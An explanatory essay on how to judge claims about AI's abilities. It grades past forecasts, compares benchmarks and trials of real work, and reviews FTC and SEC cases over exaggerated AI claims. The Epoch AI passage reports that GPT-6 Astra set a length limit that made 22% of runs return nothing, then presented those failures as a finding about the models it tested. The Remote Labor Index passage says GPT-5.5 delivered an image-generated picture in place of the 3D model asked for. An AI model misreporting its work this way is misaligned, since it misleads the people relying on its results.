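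Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* treats a job as a bundle of tasks and uses a nurse as its example. She checks on patients, draws blood, decides which new arrivals are most urgent, records vital signs and orders supplies. AI might take over the records and the orders, and help her write discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. If she spends two hours of a 12-hour shift on records and half an hour on orders, a product that does both perfectly would cover about a fifth of her job. She can work this out from a diary of her last few shifts, without knowing how the AI works.

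Experience seems to make people more cautious about what AI can do. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of* reports on a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Those with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than first-year workers did. The experienced workers may know more about what their jobs require, or their jobs may include more difficult work.

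People are less reliable about their own future. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans expected AI to destroy jobs, but workers didn't expect to lose their own. If a company claims to have built an AI nurse, a nurse can ask which of the tasks in her diary it has done on a real ward, and who did the rest. But she can't use the diary to predict whether a robot will be able to bathe patients in 2035.

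## How past predictions by companies, researchers and critics turned out

Many predictions about AI have passed their deadlines, and two attempts to grade them seem to contradict each other. In October 2026, Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. A month earlier, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public claims, showed that only one of the five forecasts it had settled had come true.

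### How to score a prediction

Anyone scoring a prediction has to fix the wording, the deadline and the judge before looking at the result. The wording alone can reverse the verdict. In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 fits that description. The Metaculus forecasting question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. OpenAI's proof doesn't yet meet those requirements, and it may never do so, because mathematicians coordinated the agents.

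If the forecaster gave a probability, the rest is arithmetic. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. The event happened, so his Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is:

(1 − 0.07)² = 0.86

A perfect forecast scores 0. The median expert in the LEAP survey gave 10% and so scored 0.81. If AI had failed, Todd's score would have been 0.005.

One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster reasons badly, because events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14. Todd's figure was also close to what the historical rate implied. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began, and at that rate the chance of another solution by the end of 2027 was about 9%. The historical rate was a poor guide only because AI had become able to do research mathematics.

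In 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on AI safety, disagreed about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. An AI did so in July 2025. At 16%, Yudkowsky's forecast was twice Christiano's, which puts him one bit ahead on a logarithmic score, since log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1. His Brier score would still be a poor 0.71, because a 16% forecast also treated the outcome as unlikely.

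Forecasters usually give a range for a quantity such as a test score. If they are 90% sure of each range, about nine in ten should contain the result. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 90% ranges on AI's abilities in 2027. Their ranges for how AI would rank in programming contests were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them can contain the result.

Most famous predictions include no probability or range, so a scorer can only judge whether they came true and, if not, whether they were late, partly true or based on a mistake.

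### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd reviewed his own forecasts and those of company leaders, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. He made some of his own forecasts for LEAP, whose panel he joined in August 2025. LiveCodeBench Pro, in the table, is a benchmark of hard programming problems.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
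| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

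Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He was more optimistic about both benchmarks than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was even further off.

In Todd's judgement, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests correcting for this, because what they said would happen within six months usually took between six and 18.

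Surprisingly, the superforecasters' skill at predicting other events did not carry over to AI. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Even the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, was too cautious about AI's progress at forecasting. Its July 2026 analysis suggested that AI had matched the superforecasters about four months earlier than the institute had expected.

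Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also thought of a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points rather than a doubling. The equivalent rise from 10% would take the score to 20%, not 12%.

Some forecasts were accurate, so it is too strong to say that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI checked the median answers in a survey about where AI would be at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecasts were too low for simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters underestimated how capable the models would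 become, but correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

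Some revenue forecasts were too low, but Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. According to a report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), OpenAI's revenue in October was running $20 billion below the company's earlier projection.

### A result that researchers expected in 2054

The largest error in Todd's review concerns mathematics. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. OpenAI published its proof 21 months after the survey.

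Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 survey invitations, received replies to 10% of them, and analyzed 1,580 people's answers. Despite the survey's size, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts took names from conferences where those companies now publish less.

The answers were also inconsistent. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, 12 years before the date for the mathematics problem. As in the 2023 survey, the median date for automating every occupation was decades later, at 2098.

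Todd writes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the mathematical breakthrough. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd doesn't quote Schmidt's wording or deadline, so we can't score Schmidt exactly from Todd's account. If "pure fantasy" means a 1% chance, Marcus's Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible.

Eric Schmidt's predictions have not always been reliable. In April 2025 he said people in the industry believed AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, but that did not happen.

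### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The Ledger lists the prediction as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still have too few of them.

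In June 2026 Hinton called his prediction "way early" and gave two reasons, quoted in Townhall. The first was that demand for scans grows when they become cheaper. If AI halves the time a radiologist needs for each scan but the number of scans doubles, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. The second was that he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of it on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post in which he only interpreted scans.

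The explanation about the job is the more convincing of the two. AI had probably not made scans much cheaper by 2023, so other causes must explain most of the growth up to then, though demand may well respond to price.

The Ledger also leaves part of the prediction ungraded. It tested whether AI had displaced radiologists, but Hinton had predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists. Hinton says that AI is now taking over the reading of scans. If he is right, his claim about the technology was wrong only in its timing, but his advice to stop training radiologists was a mistake that more time would not have corrected.

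### Amodei on 90% of the code

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He was more careful about the next step, saying that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

The deadline for 90% was therefore September 2025. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, and the answer depends heavily on that.

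| Date | Whose code | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | About 50% |
| Late 2025 | Google | 50% |
| January 2026 | Most businesses other than Anthropic | 20–40% |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% |
| May–July 2026 | Professional developers worldwide | About 47% |

The estimate for October 2025 comes from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which relied on public statements and private conversations with staff. Anthropic's later figure is from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Google's figures are from Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Fortune (2026) gives the range for other businesses. The worldwide average covers only code that agents wrote entirely and comes from JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*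 (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 developers.

Amodei's prediction was false at its deadline, even for Anthropic. It has since become nearly true at Anthropic, but it was still only about half true of programming in general in the summer of 2026. Redwood Research interprets the prediction as a 65% chance of success within six months, which implies a 35% chance of failure. A sceptic who had put the chance of failure at 80% would have scored about 1.2 bits better than Amodei under a logarithmic scoring rule, since log₂(0.80/0.35) ≈ 1.2.

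Amodei did not concede that his prediction had failed. In October 2025 he said that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer pressed him, he said that it was true of many teams but not uniformly. In February 2026 he told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places". He also called it a "very weak criterion" and complained that people had mistaken it for a prediction about jobs. That complaint has some merit, because he said in the original interview that programmers would still have to decide what to build and judge whether the design was secure. He described a series of harder tests to Patel: AI writes all the lines of code, then does 90% of today's software engineering tasks, then does all of them, and finally companies need 90% fewer engineers.

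The share of code lines written by AI is a weak measure. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand, and an AI starts adding 900 lines a day of charts and test pages that she would never have bothered to make. AI now writes 90% of her code, but she writes as much as before. So a company could reach 90% without needing fewer programmers or producing much more of value.

A year after Amodei's prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) gave a kinder assessment, calling him wrong only in that his remarks were "too facile".

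By then Amodei had made a stronger prediction. At Davos in January 2026, he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish (Fortune, 2026). The twelve months end in January 2027. In JetBrains' survey, only about 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, and writing code is only one part of the work. Unless he meant only a few leading companies, this prediction will almost certainly be late too.

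### Altman on agents and Musk on intelligence

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gave him four points out of ten, and the Ledger recorded a miss.

The part of Altman's prediction about the first agents came true, since some companies used agents in 2025, mainly for programming. The part about output did not, at least for most companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey, found that the share of large organizations that said they were scaling up their use of agents beyond trials rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. The rest of the prediction is therefore coming true late and unevenly. But because Altman wrote "may" and named no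 measure of output, he could defend the prediction against almost any result.

Elon Musk wrote in March 2024, "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." He didn't say how to test this, but one clear exception is enough to refute a claim about every human, and there were many in December 2025. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved a much smaller share of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than untrained people did on average. A year later, AI has proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but it still can't load a dishwasher. Musk's prediction has come true late and in part, much like his promises about self-driving cars.

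### Marcus and LeCun

Critics make dated predictions less often than company leaders, but in January 2025 Marcus published 25 for the year ahead. He was right that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and largely right that companies would hype agents that were still unreliable outside narrow uses. On those two questions he did better than Musk and Altman. He also suggested that the valuations of the big AI companies might begin to fall that year, but OpenAI's rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later.

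Predictions that nothing dramatic will change within a year are usually right. Someone who gives 20 bold claims a 5% chance each, and sees one come true, has an excellent average Brier score of about 0.05. But if that one claim was that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved, it may matter more than the other 19 together. A critic's record therefore needs as much scrutiny as a company's, including a check of which claims were hard to predict.

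Two of Marcus's predictions are still open, and they are better tests because both specify tasks and a date, which Altman and Musk did not do. In 2022 he named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, including cooking competently in any kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The formal proofs of 2026 suggest that he will be wrong about mathematics, while the dishwasher results suggest that his prediction about cooking holds for now. He also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

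Yann LeCun made his clearest wrong prediction in a January 2022 interview. He said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer questions about situations like this. LeCun could reply that answering correctly is different from being able to handle objects, but he had chosen an example that a language model could learn.

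LeCun's later predictions are still unresolved. In January 2025 he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current type as the central part of an AI system. Nearly two years on, the leading systems are still built around them, but the prediction runs until January 2030. The Ledger also lists as pending his claim that human-level AI is about a decade away. That claim can't be confirmed until the mid-2030s, though it would be proved wrong sooner if AI reached that level early.

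### Why Todd and the Ledger disagree

Todd and the Ledger chose different predictions. Todd looked mainly at numerical forecasts for benchmarks and revenue, areas where AI was already improving quickly. The Ledger tracks claims that attract attention, and a claim that AI will write nearly all code within months attracts more than a forecast that it will write a third of it. Only five of the Ledger's 11 predictions had been settled by early September. Predictions with short deadlines are settled first, and the most optimistic claims typically have short deadlines.

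The Ledger counts one success in five predictions, the Olympiad gold medal, and credits it to Yudkowsky, although he had committed only to a probability of at least 16%. A simple tally of hits and misses ignores how confident the forecaster was. Without this entry, the score would be none out of four, so a percentage based on five predictions means little.

The Ledger and Todd's rule also treat lateness differently. In the Ledger, Amodei's claim about code is a permanent miss because it missed its deadline, and a claim that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that never does. Under Todd's rule, something promised within six months arrives in six to 18. The share at Anthropic passed 80% after 14 months, so by that rule Amodei was only a little too optimistic. But Todd's rule is based on 18 months of unusually fast progress. It would have failed badly for Hinton's prediction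 about radiologists, and it doesn't fit Amodei's claim if "the code" means everyone's, since the worldwide share was still about 47% after 14 to 16 months.

Their findings conflict less than their headlines. Three of the Ledger's four misses came from the heads of AI companies, the one group that Todd also found too optimistic. The errors also varied by subject. The forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about test scores, mathematics and sales, whereas Hinton, Amodei and Altman were wrong about how soon AI would change other people's work.

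## From a demonstration to a job done

Company leaders see a new system in demonstrations and on benchmarks long before anyone hands a job over to it, which helps explain why they predict that AI will do other people's work sooner than it does. Evidence that AI can do a job comes in five grades.

| Evidence | What it can show | What commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen demonstration | The system did this at least once | Somebody picked the example |
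| Benchmark score | How often it succeeds on fixed tasks | The answers were in the training data, or the tasks are simpler than the job |
| Controlled trial on real work | How much difference it makes to people doing the work | The people who rely on AI most stay out of the trial |
| Sustained use | People find it worth keeping | Surveys count occasional use, and users misjudge their gains |
| Measurable economic effect | Output, profits or employment have changed | Something else caused the change |

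Evidence lower in the table takes longer to collect, so the newest systems usually have only the weakest kinds.

### Showpieces and leaked questions

In November 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick got early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and asked it for the most impressive thing he could share at its launch. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes the result, a film made entirely with code in one attempt, which Mollick judged to be at the level of a human expert. He published his prompt, which makes the demonstration more honest than most. But his request let the model choose the task, so the film is weak evidence of how it handles an ordinary request.

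He also told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to prepare the first issues. That is an impressive start, but only a year of accounts could show that the model did what he asked.

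Benchmarks prevent developers from choosing which examples to show, but the questions can leak into training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws had affected the results, so it built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on it, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. The original version also understated the progress from Sol to Astra. Astra's score was about a quarter higher than Sol's on that version, but about seven times as high on the new one.

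Users can also be unhappy with a model that scores well. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi called OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra somewhat selective. He found that most user feedback was negative, and wrote that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

### Two benchmarks made from paid work

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to resemble real jobs more closely. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a professional. They rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as highly as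 the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

An employer could not have used Opus 4.1 to cut the work by 47.6%, because somebody would have had to check which half of its output was good. The tasks were also easier than the jobs they came from. Each request contained the full context, the model had one attempt, and there was no client to talk to. When Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context, the models did worse.

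OpenAI now has a second version of the test, with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor. The test is internal, so outsiders can't judge how realistic it is.

In October 2025, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI reported a far lower figure in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They collected 240 whole projects, including product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Most were work that freelancers had already sold. The average project had taken a person 29 hours, and the median price was $200. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent's work passed for 2.5% of projects.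 Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private to prevent leaks.

The best score was 15.8% in July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on November 10, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%. The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months. That fits the record so far but can't continue for long, since two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

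Not all of the rise comes from better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July the agents ran in commercial scaffolds, with a second agent criticizing each result until the first had fixed it. But that setup was in place before Fable 5.2, and the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, so the latest jump is probably due to the model.

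The cost of an accepted project also depends on the success rate. In July, each attempt by Claude Fable 5 could cost up to $150. If every attempt had used the full budget, an accepted project would have cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, more than the $633 that the average freelancer charged. At 41.3%, it would have cost about $360, before paying anyone to check the work.

Evaluators have to check the work carefully. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the three-dimensional model the picture was supposed to show was a crude lump. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

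A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work, because the index leaves out projects that require talking to the client and those whose results take time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

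Epoch AI tried to fix this by testing models on its own employees' work, which requires the models to gather the context themselves. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would have sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six models tested, including the two newest, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

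### When programmers thought they were faster

Even a perfect test of AI working alone would not measure how much AI helps workers. To measure that, researchers need a controlled trial in which they randomly choose who uses AI or which tasks people use it for.

An early study, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), asked programmers to build a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, took about 56% less time. But everyone did the same small task from scratch, whereas most programmers spend their days changing large existing programs.

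METR's trial used that kind of work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

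The trial is weak evidence about AI in general, because it involved 16 people, mature projects and the tools of early 2025. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) considered the slowdown much less robust than its finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. That finding matters for every survey that asks workers how much time they save. METR (2026) still runs such surveys because they are cheap, but says their worst problem is that respondents struggle with complex numerical questions.

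METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of the participants said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts two to two hours each but doesn't help with the others. AI saves 16% of the total time, but if the programmer withholds those two tasks, the trial would show no saving.

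Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, and those who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. METR called the results unreliable and is redesigning the study. So the best-known evidence that AI slows programmers down is out of date, and nobody has an equally good measurement to replace it.

### Who uses AI and what has changed

People's willingness to keep using a tool is evidence that it helps them, but surveys often define use very loosely. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. In December 2026, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. The overall figure counts small and large businesses equally, so it can be far below the share of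 employees who use AI.

Evidence about a particular task is more informative. Epoch AI dropped making simple charts from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate chart-making in their daily work.

Economic effects are harder to find. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies said AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. The economist Garicano points out in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off* that the US unemployment rate is 4.1%, half a point higher than when ChatGPT came out. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is about 1% of US layoffs and dismissals in a normal half-year, and companies may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales.

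AI may be affecting jobs more through reduced hiring than through layoffs. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) describes interviews that Anthropic's economists held with staff at 58 American companies. Only two companies had eliminated a job completely and dismissed someone because of automation, but two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would without AI. Nine had cut back on contractors. All 58 were Anthropic's customers, and their estimates of how many people they would otherwise have hired are no more reliable than the programmers' estimates of their own speed.

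### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that we should expect slow change. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganizing work around them. Inventing a method can take only months, but reorganizing work usually takes decades. For example, factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came much later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work.

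Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its warnings came after the doctor had noticed the problem.

The obvious objection is that customers are not waiting decades to buy AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

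Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that buying a tool is only the third of their four steps. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. And $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP, even before excluding the money that comes from other countries. The reply is convincing about the economy as a whole, but it doesn't show that reorganization must take decades this time. Six AI startups that Anthropic interviewed estimated they would need four times as many employees without AI. New companies have no old routines to change, so they may show what established ones will do later.

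Slow adoption can therefore mean that a system isn't good enough, or that something else, such as price, stands in the way. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical work tasks in the United States but are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of tasks. If prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Missing ability is also an obstacle, since robots can do most of the tasks in that three-quarters only in limited settings.

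Staff can also be an obstacle, regardless of what the AI can do. According to Qubit, automation ordered from above often stalls because it depends on experts who don't want to build their own replacements. Some employees hide the time they save, and one manager complained that staff spent ten free hours a week walking their dogs.

Slow adoption is better evidence of missing ability when the AI is cheap and legal, buyers have known about it for a while, and they can switch without reorganizing anything. A small business that needs a logo can try AI this afternoon and hire a freelancer tomorrow if the result is bad. If these businesses keep going back to freelancers, the AI probably isn't good enough. It is also a bad sign when companies try a product and abandon it because of its mistakes.

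An AI's ability can also rise for years with little effect and then suddenly matter. Hong and colleagues suggest this is why the economic impact lags behind the scores. If the AI's work meets 65% of the requirements, an employee has to check and repair it, so the task stays with them. Once the AI meets all the requirements, as it nearly does for simple charts, the employer can hand the task to it.

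### What a seller has to prove

In the United States, a company must have evidence for a factual claim about its product before advertising the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, calls this evidence a reasonable basis. How much is enough depends on the claim, the harm a false one would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

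DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it billed as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC accused it of never testing whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and of not hiring any lawyers. The company settled for $193,000, and the final order of 2025 bars it from claiming to perform like a real lawyer without sufficient evidence. A comparison with lawyers' work on the services it sells, similar to GDPval, would come much closer to sufficient evidence than one good letter to a landlord.

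A company can't defend an accuracy claim with a test that doesn't match how its product is used. Workado advertised that its program could recognize AI-written text with 98% accuracy. In April 2025, the FTC said the underlying model had been trained for academic writing, and that independent tests found it 53% accurate on general text, little better than a coin toss. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

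The first cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought over "AI washing", or exaggerating a company's use of AI, were about whether the AI existed. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled for a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had never done so.

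Later cases concerned hidden human work. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying its drive-through ordering system eliminated the need for people to take orders, when people had to help with the vast majority of orders. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand, and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

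The law is more lenient about forecasts because nobody can test them when the speaker makes them. Tesla's lawyers argued, about self-driving cars, that a missed date doesn't prove the speaker was lying, and they were right. Congress also wanted companies to tell investors about their plans without being sued over every disappointment. Since 1995, the law has protected a listed company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if the person suing can't prove that the company knew it was false.

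The protection doesn't cover statements about the present, cases brought by the SEC, or a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Anthropic can't rely on it for its prospectus. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that investors can sue over a sincere opinion in the documents for a share sale if the company misled them by leaving out important facts about the opinion's basis.

These rules give companies a reason to say what their AI will do rather than what it does now. A company needs little evidence today to say "Our agent will replace most paralegals by 2028," but it needs test results to say "Our agent reviews contracts as accurately as a paralegal." A buyer who hears the first claim can ask the seller to put the second one in the contract.
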